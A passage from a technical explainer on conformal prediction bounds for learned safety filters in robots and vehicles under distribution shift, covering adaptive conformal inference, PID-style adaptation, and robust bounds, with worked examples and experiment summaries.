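The assumption is hard to justify here. The problem's dynamics are deterministic, so each state and action has a single score. Two different scores, treated as point distributions, have a total variation distance of 1 however close they are, so the condition, taken literally, fails even when the model error is smooth. The assumption suits noisy systems better, where nearby inputs can have overlapping score distributions.

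A small ρ concentrates the weight on nearby examples, which reduces the penalty but increases the planned step's share of the total weight. Each of the 15 steps has a miscoverage allowance of 0.1/15, or 0.67%, so the bound is infinite unless the recorded weights add up to at least 149. The researchers used ρ = 0.97 for a simulated car, which halves the weight every 23 units of distance, and ρ = 0.8 for a quadcopter, which halves it every 3 units.

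In the car's hardest test, the training data came from two separate strips of road. In the gap between them, the car sped up and was pulled towards an obstacle, neither of which happened in the training data. The researchers compared three controllers over ten runs each.

| Controller | Failed runs | Average closest distance to the obstacle's centre |
|---|---|---|
| No error bound | 2 | 1.32 m |
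| Bound of the same size in all directions | 1 | 1.38 m |
| Ellipsoidal bound | 0 | 1.46 m |

In the quadcopter test, an unfamiliar downward pull acted near the obstacle. The controller without bounds completed 4 of 10 flights. The one with ellipsoidal bounds completed 8, and one of its two failures was a numerical problem that caused no collision. Its planning steps took 222 ms on average instead of 63 ms. It had the fewest failures in both tests, but ten runs are too few to distinguish failure rates of 0%, 10% and 20%.

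In another test, the car entered a region without training data and its first errors fell outside the bounds, so the weights alone didn't make the bounds valid there. The errors came back inside as the controller added new observations to the calibration set. This happened faster with smaller initial calibration sets, because each new observation then counted for more against the old, distant data.

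Each new plan also weakens the guarantee by adding at least 0.67 percentage points to the permitted probability of failure. After 150 plans, that probability reaches 100% even if the penalty is zero.

### Why ratios over whole runs become extreme

A safety guarantee has to cover a whole run, so the engineers might want to reweight whole runs instead of single steps. If only the policy has changed, the ratio for a run is easy to write down. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the policy chooses the action u_t and by the probability that the machine then moves to the next state. The starting state and the machine's behaviour are the same under both policies, so these factors cancel, which leaves

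w(run) = ∏ₜ π_new(u_t|x_t) / π_old(u_t|x_t).

The engineers can compute the ratio without knowing the dynamics, but it is a product with one factor per step, so small differences between the policies multiply.

Suppose the old policy brakes hard with probability 0.5 at each step and gently otherwise, while the new policy brakes hard with probability 0.7. Each hard braking multiplies a run's weight by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each gentle one multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The average squared weight is 0.5 × 1.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 1.16 for one step and 1.16^T for T steps. The effective number of runs is approximately the number recorded divided by this average.

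| Steps in a run | Effective number of runs out of 1,000, if the new policy brakes hard with probability 0.6 | The same for probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 862 |
| 10 | 676 | 227 |
| 20 | 456 | 51 |
| 50 | 141 | 0.6 |

At 50 steps, a typical recorded run has 25 hard brakings and a weight of 0.013, while a typical new run has 35 and a weight of about 61. If the 1,000 recorded weights add up to their expected total of 1,000, the bound is infinite for any new run with 36 or more hard brakings, which is about 45% of new runs. The coverage guarantee still holds, but for those runs the bound means only that the error is finite.

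The effective sample size computed from recorded runs is usually higher than the 0.6 in the table. The runs with the largest ratios were rare under the old policy, so they tend to be missing from the recordings, and their weights are left out of the calculation. Engineers who rely on the computed figure can overestimate how much they can learn about the new policy from their recordings.

Most safety filters are also deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in a given state. Even if the old policy chose among continuous actions at random, that exact action had probability zero, so the ratio is infinite after a single step. Adding some randomness to the new policy makes the ratio finite, but the per-step ratios still multiply over the run.

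## Can the bound be adjusted during operation?

A machine can adjust the bound during operation, because after each step it can compare the model's prediction with what happened. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which uses these comparisons to widen the bound after a miss and narrow it slightly after a hit. Reweighting depends on less direct evidence, namely recordings of the right kinds of state and an estimate of how their frequencies have changed.

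### Adaptive conformal inference

At step t, the bound is the (1−α_t)-quantile of the recorded scores. The level α_t usually starts at the permitted miscoverage α. Once the true outcome is known, err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and the next level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here γ is a step size, unrelated to the constant in the barrier condition. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. A miss on the first step therefore moves the bound from the 90% quantile to the 90.45% quantile. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α_t stays level on average only when 10% of the steps are misses. If α_t falls below 0, the bound becomes infinite. If it rises above 1, the method rejects every outcome, so the step counts as a miss.

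The original threshold failed in 30% of states for the car that moved to the rainy place. If the largest recorded scores all come from wet roads, the 98% quantile of the old recordings leaves a fifth of the wet scores above it. Half of the states are now wet, so this gives a miss rate of 10%, and α_t has to fall from 0.1 to 0.02. At first, α_t falls by 0.001 per step on average. If the miss rate falls in proportion to α_t, the excess over 10% halves about every 55 steps, or every 5.5 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second. The whole adjustment produces 0.08/0.005 = 16 more misses than the target rate allows.

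The engineers don't have to specify that the roads are wet, because the rule uses only the errors. It therefore responds in the same way to brake wear, which is not a covariate shift.

A larger step size makes the bound adapt faster but also less steady. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row make the bound infinite, compared with 23 for γ = 0.005. Gibbs and Candès find that, in a simplified model where the environment moves at random between hidden conditions, the best γ is proportional to the square root of the average change per step in the ideal level. The miss rate fluctuates even when nothing changes. They show that for γ = 0.005 and an ideal quantile estimate, it typically deviates from the target by at most 5 percentage points.

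They tested the method on daily stock volatility, with a target coverage of 90%. A fixed level clearly failed for four of the twelve stocks. For example, it did not cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. When they used a score that did not divide the error by the predicted volatility, coverage varied much more, because the typical size of the score kept changing.

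### The limit on the long-run miss rate

The guarantee follows from two observations. The first is that α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When α_t is below 0, the bound is infinite, so there is no miss and α_t rises. A single step changes α_t by less than γ, so α_t can't fall below −γ. When α_t is above 1, every step is a miss and α_t falls, so by the same argument it can't exceed 1 + γ.

The second is that the updates add up. After T steps,

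α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ · Σ (α − err_t),

and therefore

Σ (err_t − α) = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ.

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, dividing by T gives

|miss rate over T steps − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.005 and α₁ = 0.1, the limit is 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000.

Most of this gap covers cases where the bounds hold more often than intended. For safety, the engineers need only a limit on misses. The number of misses exceeds αT by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ = 21, however long the drive, so the miss rate after 1,000 steps is at most 12.1%.

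The limit holds for every possible sequence of errors, including errors the filter causes by changing its own margin. But it relies on the infinite bound, which leaves the filter with no admissible action. It also doesn't guarantee useful bounds. A method that gives an infinite bound in nine steps out of ten and rejects every outcome in the tenth would have a miss rate of exactly 10%.

### Conformal PID control

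Engineers have long used PID controllers, for example to hold a temperature steady. They respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's trend. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) apply the same idea to the error bound with a three-part method.

The first adjusts the bound q_t itself, instead of the quantile level:

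q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

If η is 0.01 m/s² and α is 0.1, a miss raises the margin by 0.009 m/s² and a hit lowers it by 0.001 m/s². The margin no longer jumps to infinity after a series of misses. If the scores lie between −b and b, the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most (b + η)/(ηT), and the engineers don't need to know b. ACI is a special case in which the score is the error's rank among past errors.

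The second part adds a correction based on how far the total number of misses is above or below the target. The correction is small while this gap is small, and grows steeply as the gap approaches a limit. With this correction, the long-run guarantee holds even if the scores have no upper limit.

The third part is a separate model that predicts the next score, so that the bound can widen before a miss occurs. In late 2020 and early 2021, the official ensemble forecast of COVID-19 deaths in California gave intervals meant to cover 80% of outcomes, but they missed in 8 weeks out of 10. Conformal PID control missed in 3 weeks out of 10. Its score model used data from all 50 states, most of which had their winter wave at about the same time. A car could use a rain forecast in the same way if engineers had data on how rain affects the model's errors.

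The settings for a PID controller's three parts affect both the coverage and the width of the bound. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) therefore combines several PID controllers with different settings instead of using one chosen in advance.

### Is a long-run average enough for safety?

ACI limits only the share of misses over a long drive, but an operator wants to know whether the car is safe now. Barber and Tibshirani call this long-run limit a weaker guarantee than the usual one. At ten steps a second, an hour-long drive has 36,000 steps, and α = 0.1 allows 3,600 misses. These could all occur in the six minutes when the car is closest to other vehicles.

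The bound also widens only after misses have occurred, and it may be too narrow when conditions change. On dry roads, the original threshold fails in only 5% of states, so during a long dry spell ACI narrows the bound until it fails in 10%. When the rain starts, the narrowed bound fails more often than the original would have.

Finally, the controller has to observe the true outcome. This is easy for a model that predicts the car's state a tenth of a second ahead. A prediction of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds can't be checked until then. Gibbs and Candès leave such delays as an open problem. And if a filter replaces a proposed action, nobody finds out whether that action would have caused a crash.

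Supporters of online adaptation can reply that a miss does not always cause an accident. If a car brakes lightly on a wet road, well behind the next vehicle, and slows down less than predicted, the system responds by widening the margin. With luck, the margin will be wide enough by the time the gap becomes critical.

Adjusting the bound during operation works only if the bound first fails in harmless situations that resemble the dangerous ones. Light braking may reveal little about hard braking on the same road, because the tyres slide only above a certain force. The case for adjustment is therefore stronger for gradual changes, such as brake wear, than for a sudden patch of ice.

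### Planning around moving agents

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) is an early application to robot planning. An earlier method by some of the same researchers required recorded trajectories and assumed the robot didn't affect how other agents moved. The new method starts without recorded trajectories and calibrates its bounds on the agents it is currently observing, so it can adapt when they react to the robot. The researchers tested it on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee.

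The planner predicts several steps ahead and needs a bound for each of them. It can't yet check the prediction it has just made for six steps ahead, so it checks the one it made six steps ago:

score at time t = distance between the agent's position now and the position predicted for now, τ steps ago.

The planner uses the ACI rule to update a separate level for each look-ahead τ. This solves the problem of missing outcomes but adds a delay, because the error of a six-step prediction affects the bound only six steps after the prediction is made.

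The coverage theorem applies only to predictions one step ahead. Extending it would require the errors of old and current predictions to be independent and identically distributed, and Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. The multi-step bounds the planner uses therefore have no guarantee.

To avoid choosing one step size, the researchers ran several in parallel and gave more weight to those with better recent coverage. In a test on a swinging double pendulum, they used nine step sizes, from 0.0008 to 0.08. With a starting level of 0.1, the smallest alone would allow 126 more misses than the target rate permits, and the largest about two more.

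*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same predictor for robots that can't observe their full state. The method builds a shield, a kind of safety filter, from the prediction regions while the robot is running.

Conformal decision theory, which Jordan Lekeufack and colleagues proposed, does without prediction regions. It adjusts the decision rule directly through a number λ that controls how boldly the robot acts, such as how close it may pass to a pedestrian. After each step, the robot records a loss, for instance 1 if it came too close and 0 otherwise, and updates

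λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − loss_t),

where ε is the permitted average loss. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, one close pass lowers λ by 0.098, and it takes 49 clear steps to undo this. The average loss approaches ε or less for every sequence of events, provided that some setting of λ is cautious enough to keep the loss below ε. Stopping may be such a setting in an empty corridor, but not in a crowd that walks into the robot.

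This rule responds to the outcomes that matter, whereas ACI responds to prediction errors. But if the loss counts only collisions, the robot has to collide before it becomes more cautious. Engineers can avoid this by counting near misses too.

### Adjusting when a safety filter takes over

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply ACI to a learned safety filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. At each step, their method, ACoFi, either lets a task policy act or hands control to a learned safe policy.

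The decision uses two learned functions. V(y) estimates how safe state y is if the safe policy takes over immediately, and a negative value means that failure is likely. Q(y,u) estimates the same quantity if the machine first takes action u. Both estimates can be wrong, especially in states that were rare in training.

The true safety value is never observed, so the method compares Q with a second estimate made one step later:

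R_t = 0.02 · l(y_t) + 0.98 · min{l(y_t), V(y_{t+1})},

where l(y_t) is the car's distance to the nearest obstacle, which the researchers took from the simulator. The score is

max{Q(y_t,u_t) − R_t, 0}.

The score is positive only when Q was too optimistic. If an action turned out safer than predicted, the score is 0. An ordinary error score would count errors in both directions equally.

ACI turns past scores into a bound q. The task policy may act if

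Q(y,u_task) ≥ q + 0.98ε + 0.02 · l(y),

where ε is a small positive safety threshold. Otherwise the safe policy acts. The ordinary filter in the comparison requires only Q(y,u_task) ≥ ε. After many misses q becomes infinite, but the filter still has an action available, because it switches to the safe policy.

The theorem states that, in the long run, V(y_{t+1}) is at least

(Q(y_t,u_t) − q − 0.02 · l(y_t))/0.98

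in a share of at least 1 − α of all steps. The switching rule keeps this lower limit at or above ε whenever the task policy acts. So the share of all steps in which the task policy acts and V then falls below ε is at most α in the long run.

The guarantee applies to the learned function V, not to collisions, and V may be wrong. It also applies to all steps together, so if the task policy acts in only half of them, a fraction of up to 2α of its actions may lead to a value below ε. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and don't claim that the safe policy is actually safe.

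They first tested ACoFi on a Dubins car, a simple simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed and steers left, right or straight ahead. Using overhead images, the car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The training data contained no disturbances, but three of the four tests added random ones to the speed, the steering or both. The next table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, with α = 0.2. A step counts as unsafe if V is 0.1 or less.

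| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, task policy alone | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Steps under the safe policy, fixed threshold | Steps under the safe policy, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Every run reached all five goals. ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps in each test, but it also used the safe policy more often, and a higher fixed threshold might have had the same effect. The theorem explains little of the reduction in unsafe steps, since α = 0.2 would allow about 120 misses in 600 steps.

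The second test is more informative. In Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for testing safe control, a car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, the fixed threshold averaged 140.1 unsafe steps and used the safe policy for 435 steps. With α = 0.4, ACoFi averaged 44.0 unsafe steps and used the safe policy for 416. It therefore intervened slightly less often but at better moments. With α = 0.1, unsafe steps fell to 19.9 and steps under the safe policy rose to 463.

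The car reached far fewer goals with either filter. The task policy alone reached 5.92 per run, compared with 1.16 for the fixed threshold and 0.80 to 1.32 for ACoFi.

### Responding more strongly to severe misses

ACI changes the bound by the same amount after a harmless miss and after a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this severity-blindness in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. They replace err_t with the loss

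L_t = err_t · (1 + βc_t),

where c_t is 0 if the system satisfied the safety constraint and otherwise measures the violation on a scale up to 1. A harmless miss has a loss of 1, as in ACI. With β = 10, a miss that leads to a violation of severity 0.5 has a loss of 6 and widens the bound about six times as much.

The average of L_t converges to α. If every violation of the constraint involves a miss, then in the long run the share of steps with a violation is at most α and the average cost is at most α/β. The miss rate is also lower when misses are more severe. If their average cost is c̄, the miss rate approaches α/(1 + βc̄). For α = 0.1, β = 10 and c̄ = 0.5, that is 1.7% instead of 10%.

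Both limits assume that the controller can always find an action that satisfies the tightened constraint, however wide the margin. Wu and colleagues argue that a recovery action such as emergency braking ensures this. On ice, braking may not be enough, so a violation can occur even when the bound holds.

They compared the methods on four simulated systems whose task objectives rewarded leaving the safe set. The next table gives results for MountainCar, a standard benchmark with a car on a hilly track. Lower values are better in all three result columns.

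| Method | α | Steps with a violation | Average cost | Task objective (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Conformal PID | 0.1 | 5.90% | 0.00341 | −2.05 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| ACI | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

At α = 0.1, cost-aware adaptation reduced violations by about three quarters and made task performance about 7% worse. But ordinary ACI at α = 0.01 did better on all three measures, so on this benchmark engineers could have obtained the improvement by choosing a smaller α.

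The stronger response may be more useful after a sudden change. In one simulated run of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, the dynamics changed and the system left the safe set under both methods. With α = 0.5, the cost-aware version brought it back after one violation, while ACI had ten over the same period. But the stronger response could begin only after the first severe violation.

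### Coverage and safety in adaptive cruise control

A bound can have the right miss rate while the car repeatedly breaks the safety rule. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the miss rate and the rule violations separately for adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front.

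Their main experiment used 12 fixed driving policies, 11 of them learned. They tested each policy from 25 starting states in four physical conditions, both with the leader braking once and with it driving in stop–go traffic. This gave 2,400 runs of up to 50 seconds for each filter. A run counted as safe if the gap never fell below 3 m plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds.

| Filter | Safe runs out of 2,400 |
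|---|---|
| None | 1,001 |
| Barrier condition, one model | 1,785 |
| Fixed conformal margin of 0.092 | 2,133 |
| ACI margin | 2,137 |
| Adaptive margin and model selection | 2,262 |
| Fixed margin of 0.45 | 2,287 |
| Barrier condition, eight models | 2,375 |

No collisions occurred when a filter was used, compared with 904 without one. ACI saved only four more runs than the fixed conformal margin. The researchers' own adaptive filter did better. It uses the errors from the last 100 steps and never lets the margin fall below its original value, but it doesn't have ACI's coverage guarantee.

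The timing of the errors probably explains why ACI helped so little. The model assumes the leader keeps a constant speed. When the leader brakes at 4 m/s², its speed changes by 0.4 m/s in one step of 0.1 seconds, so the model error is at least 0.4, more than four times the calibrated bound. In the runs with a single braking manoeuvre, the leader brakes for 2 seconds and later accelerates for 3, which together take up 50 of the 500 steps. If the bound fails in all 50 and in no others, the miss rate is exactly the permitted 10%, even though the bound fails throughout the braking.

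The 10 quiet seconds before the leader brakes make the problem worse. With the study's step size of 0.01, 100 steps without a miss raise α_t from 0.1 to 0.2, so the margin shrinks just before the car needs it. This version of ACI also kept α_t between 0.01 and 0.5, which rules out the infinite margins that the proof of the long-run guarantee requires. Because the method took its quantiles from 500 scores recorded in normal driving, its margin could never exceed the 99% quantile of those scores.

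In 184 cases from a separate set of tests, the run broke the safety rule even though the bound held in at least 90% of independent single steps. When Zhou and colleagues prevented the ACI margin from falling below its original value, coverage rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, but the same 157 of 180 runs stayed safe. A fixed margin chosen on separate development runs kept 162 safe and the researchers' adaptive filter kept 158 safe, a difference too small to show which was better.

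Correcting the model had a much larger effect on the errors. After the researchers added the leader's possible accelerations to the model, the largest error fell from about 0.4 to 0.0035. They chose those accelerations after seeing the test, so real traffic would be harder to predict.

The success of the eight-model barrier filter also calls for some caution, because its eight models included all four physical conditions in the main experiment, even the heavier car and the steeper road. It therefore had information about the shift that ACI had to estimate from errors. Its constraint also limits how fast the car may approach the boundary, whereas the conformal filters only check that the next state is far enough inside it. This probably makes the barrier filter brake earlier.

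Zhou and colleagues describe what is needed for coverage to imply safety for a single step. The margin must be about 1.8 times the error bound, because an error in the predicted state can change the safety function by up to 1.8 times as much. The filter must apply this margin to the model that the engineers calibrated, and the action the car finally takes must satisfy the resulting constraint. In a test with this margin and the calibrated model, no action satisfied all the constraints in 812 of 90,000 steps. The car then braked as hard as it could, but the gap was still too small in 439 of those steps.

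## Can the bound be widened in advance to cover a limited shift?

Robust conformal prediction widens the bound before deployment, whereas online adaptation widens it only after misses have occurred. Engineers state how far the deployment distribution may lie from the calibration distribution, then choose the smallest threshold that gives coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution within that distance. They don't need to know the likelihood ratio of each state, but they do need a limit on the shift and a way to measure it.

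### Two rules for widening

One rule widens the bound using the total variation distance d between the calibration and deployment distributions. A shift can raise the probability of a miss by at most d, so engineers who know that d is at most ε can calibrate at a miscoverage of α − ε instead of α. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, they use the 95% quantile instead of the 90% quantile, which requires at least 19 calibration examples instead of nine.

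In the two-region example, the share of wet roads rises from 10% to 50%, so ε = 0.4, α − ε is negative, and no finite bound exists. The rule already fails when ε reaches α, because a shift of that size could replace a tenth of all states with states in which the model is arbitrarily wrong.

The other rule uses the largest likelihood ratio, Γ. Under covariate shift, the miscoverage in deployment is the average of w(X)m(X) over the calibration distribution, where w is the likelihood ratio and m is the miss rate. If w(x) never exceeds Γ, this average is at most Γ times the calibration miscoverage. The engineers can therefore calibrate at α/Γ to keep the miscoverage in deployment at or below α.

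For the two regions, the largest ratio is 5, so the calibration level is 2%. With 100 examples, the bound is the ⌈0.98 × 101⌉ = 99th smallest score. The rule needs at least 49 examples to give a finite bound.

If the largest scores all come from wet roads, this bound is no wider than necessary, because online adaptation also had to reach the 98% quantile in the rainy place. If errors were equally large on both surfaces, the bound would fail in only 2% of states and the car would be needlessly cautious.

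The ratio rule works here because it assumes that deployment has no states missing from the recordings. If icy roads, absent from calibration, make up 5% of deployment, the largest ratio is infinite and the rule gives no finite bound. The total variation rule still works, with ε = 0.05. Even if its bound fails in every icy state, the miscoverage is at most 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75%. This guarantee is an average over all deployment states, so the car may have no protection at all on ice.

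### Limits on the average change in the ratio

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) developed robust conformal prediction for a family of distances called f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(w) over the calibration distribution, where w is again the likelihood ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For example, f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, which is large when some states become much more common. Total variation is also an f-divergence, with f(w) = ½|w − 1|.

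The worst case is easy to compute because coverage depends only on whether a score lies within the threshold. Suppose the threshold covers a share β of the calibration distribution and a share z of deployment. The smallest χ² divergence that allows this is (z − β)²/(β(1 − β)). If the engineers know that the divergence is at most ρ, the lowest possible coverage is therefore

z = β − √(ρβ(1 − β)).

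The widened bound is the β-quantile of the calibration scores, with a small correction for the finite sample, where β is the level at which z equals 1 − α. This level depends on f, ρ and α, but not on the scores.

The next table compares the three limits for α = 0.1. Each cell gives the miscoverage at which the engineers have to calibrate, with the size of the shift in brackets. A higher percentage means a narrower bound.

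| Measure of the shift | Wet roads rise from 10% to 50% | Snowy roads rise from 0.1% to 2% | Icy roads rise from 0% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | no finite bound (0.4) | 8.1% (0.019) | 5% (0.05) |
| χ² divergence | 0.51% (1.78) | 1.9% (0.36) | no finite bound (infinite) |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 2% (5) | 0.5% (20) | no finite bound (infinite) |

No measure is best for all three shifts. Total variation suits shifts that affect a small share of states, however strange those states are. A limit on the ratio suits large changes in the proportions of familiar states. Engineers who know several limits can use whichever gives the narrowest bound, since each bound guarantees coverage by itself. With the wrong measure, they may conclude that no bound is possible when 100 recordings would have been enough with another measure.

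Cauchois and colleagues limit the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) objects that this limit doesn't distinguish between a changed mix of states and a changed relation between state and outcome, so the bound covers both and can be wider than necessary. The paper treats the two kinds of shift separately to get a more efficient method.

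Knowing the kind of shift can help a lot. Suppose only the shares of wet and dry roads can change, by at most 0.4, so that at most half of the deployment states are wet. A threshold that fails in 20% of wet states and in no dry ones then keeps the miscoverage to at most 10%, although total variation alone gives no finite bound.

### States that move slightly

A small change in every state can make all three measures useless. Suppose the engineers record a car that always drives at 15 m/s, and the car later drives at 15.5 m/s. The old and new states don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 and the other two measures are infinite. Yet the model is probably almost as accurate as before.

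Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the farthest any of it has to move, which is 0.5 m/s in this example. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance, a movement of at most a raises it by at most ka, so the engineers add ka to the ordinary bound. With k = 0.02 m/s² per m/s, they add 0.01 m/s². For a deterministic machine, this limit on the score's change is the Lipschitz assumption again, applied only over the distance the states may move.

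Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, combine small movements with arbitrary ones. In a Lévy–Prokhorov set, every example may move by up to a, and a share of up to ε may then go anywhere. For a large calibration set, the worst-case bound is

(1 − α + ε)-quantile of the scores + ka.

When a = 0, this is the total variation rule, and when ε = 0, it is the ∞-Wasserstein rule. As before, ε must be smaller than α. The movement can affect outcomes as well as inputs, so the bound also covers a small change in how the machine responds, such as slight brake wear.

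Aolaritei and colleagues tested the bound on image classifiers with a 90% coverage target. They added random noise to every pixel of the test images to represent local movement and changed up to 5% of the labels to represent arbitrary movement. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as both changes grew, while the Lévy–Prokhorov bound stayed valid.

The result depends partly on how they chose k. A Lipschitz constant for the whole input space gave a loose bound, so they set k = 2, a relatively small value that kept coverage valid in their tests. An engineer who hasn't yet seen the shifted data can't choose k this way.

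They also used photographs of wild animals from cameras in new locations, where nobody had set the size of the shift. Several combinations of the two parameters, local and arbitrary change, restored 90% coverage, and the best gave prediction sets of about 7 out of 182 classes. But the researchers found these combinations by measuring coverage on the new photographs, and they leave estimating the parameters automatically to future work.

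### Predicting whether a run will stay safe

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use robust bounds to predict, while a machine is running, whether it will meet a safety requirement. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on a whole trajectory. Each run gets a score that is positive if the run meets the requirement, and larger when the margin is wider.

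In the first example, a simulated F-16 aircraft has to stay at least 60 ft above the ground up to time step 105. Its margin is the lowest height it reaches minus 60 ft. At step 100, a neural network predicts the heights at the remaining five steps, and the score is the predicted margin minus the true margin. If the predicted margin exceeds the conformal bound on this score, the aircraft meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − α.

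The researchers took one simulated flight and added random noise to the height, with a standard deviation of 3 ft in calibration and 3.5 ft in deployment. They allowed 20% miscoverage and estimated the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment scores at 0.142. The robust method subtracts this distance from the allowed miscoverage and so calibrates at 5.8%. With 2,000 calibration runs, it uses the 1,885th smallest score instead of the 1,601st. They repeated the experiment 50 times with 100 test flights each, and only the robust bound achieved the desired 80% coverage.

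The method works here because it measures the shift in the scores. The noise is independent at each of the 106 time steps, so small differences at each step add up, and the total variation distance between complete height records is about 0.74. If the method used a limit on that distance instead, it could not achieve a miscoverage of 20%. The distance between the score distributions is much smaller, but estimating it requires scores from deployment.

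Zhao and colleagues also bound the prediction error at every future step, so that an operator can see when and why a violation is likely. They use the largest scaled error in the run as the score. An earlier version of this method divided the allowed miscoverage among the steps. With five steps, each would get 0.04, which is less than the shift of 0.142, so no finite bound would exist. With the new version, even the ordinary bound reached 80% coverage in the F-16 example, because the method is conservative.

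Their second system is a simulated robot arm that picks up a small box, moves it slowly past a human inspector and puts it down. Both horizontal coordinates of the box's starting position lie between 0.40 and 0.60 m in calibration and between 0.41 and 0.61 m in deployment. This shift puts 9.75% of the new starting positions outside the calibration square, where the likelihood ratio is infinite. Reweighting by starting position therefore fails, but the total variation distance is only 0.0975. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to requirements that involve space as well as time.

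### Generating calibration data for the current environment

Engineers can first make the shift smaller instead of widening the bound to cover a large one. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) present a four-step method that assumes the environment changes with a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density.

1. Record how wrong a motion predictor is in several environments, and train a diffusion model on these errors. A diffusion model turns random noise into realistic samples, and this one takes the observed quantity as an additional input.
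2. During operation, measure the observed quantity and generate errors for its current value.
3. Use the generated errors as calibration scores, and widen the resulting bound to cover the remaining difference between generated and real errors.
4. Plan a path that stays clear of the other agents' predicted positions by at least this bound.

If the widening is large enough and the planner finds an admissible path at every step, the robot avoids collisions throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α.

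The researchers tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to get past two oncoming agents, one in each lane. They created ten environments in which the agents' destinations moved steadily sideways, trained the diffusion model on five and held out the other five. The observed quantity was the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period, and the target coverage was 90%.

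| Calibration data | Widened bound? | Result when the vehicle planned only once |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | no | frequent safety violations |
| Generated for the current environment | no | some safety violations |
| Generated for the current environment | yes | nearly perfect safety, with 90% coverage in all ten environments |

When the vehicle replanned at every step, it had fewer collisions even where coverage was poor. So widening the bound mattered most for a vehicle that couldn't correct its plan.

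Generating the data slows planning, which took about 42 ms per step on its own and less than 0.5 seconds with 500 to 1,000 generated samples. Rahaman and colleagues consider this feasible in real time, but each step of their simulation represents only 0.125 seconds, so a vehicle that replans at every step may need a faster generator.

The approach also depends on which quantity is observed. If two environments have the same traffic density but different driving habits, the diffusion model generates the same errors for both, so the widening has to cover the whole difference.

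### How can engineers know the size of the shift?

Every robust bound requires a limit on the shift, but engineers have to choose that limit before they know what deployment will be like. If the true shift exceeds it, the guarantee no longer holds at the stated level.

Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible size for the shift from the calibration data. They reason that future data could shift at least as much as the existing data vary from one part to another. One of their procedures picks random directions in the input space and, along each one, takes every slice that contains at least a chosen share of the data. It then raises the threshold until, for most of the directions, coverage reaches the target in every slice. A faster version uses part of the data to find the direction in which the scores increase most, and checks only slices along that direction. In both versions, the threshold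 corresponds to a divergence ρ, and the bound holds for every shift of at most that size.

For the two regions, suppose the smallest permitted slice contains 10% of the states. Wet roads form such a slice, so the threshold has to cover 90% of wet states. If the largest scores all come from wet roads, the threshold is the 99% quantile of all scores, which is enough even where every road is wet. But no slice of the data contains ice, so the procedure can't estimate the model's error there. Cauchois and colleagues describe their approach to estimating the shift as heuristic.

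Engineers can also estimate the shift from deployment data. To check their method on the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues compared the scores of 800 calibration runs with those of 800 deployment runs. But engineers with that many deployment runs could calibrate on them directly and would not need a robust bound. Four deployment runs are enough for a finite bound at a miscoverage of 20%.

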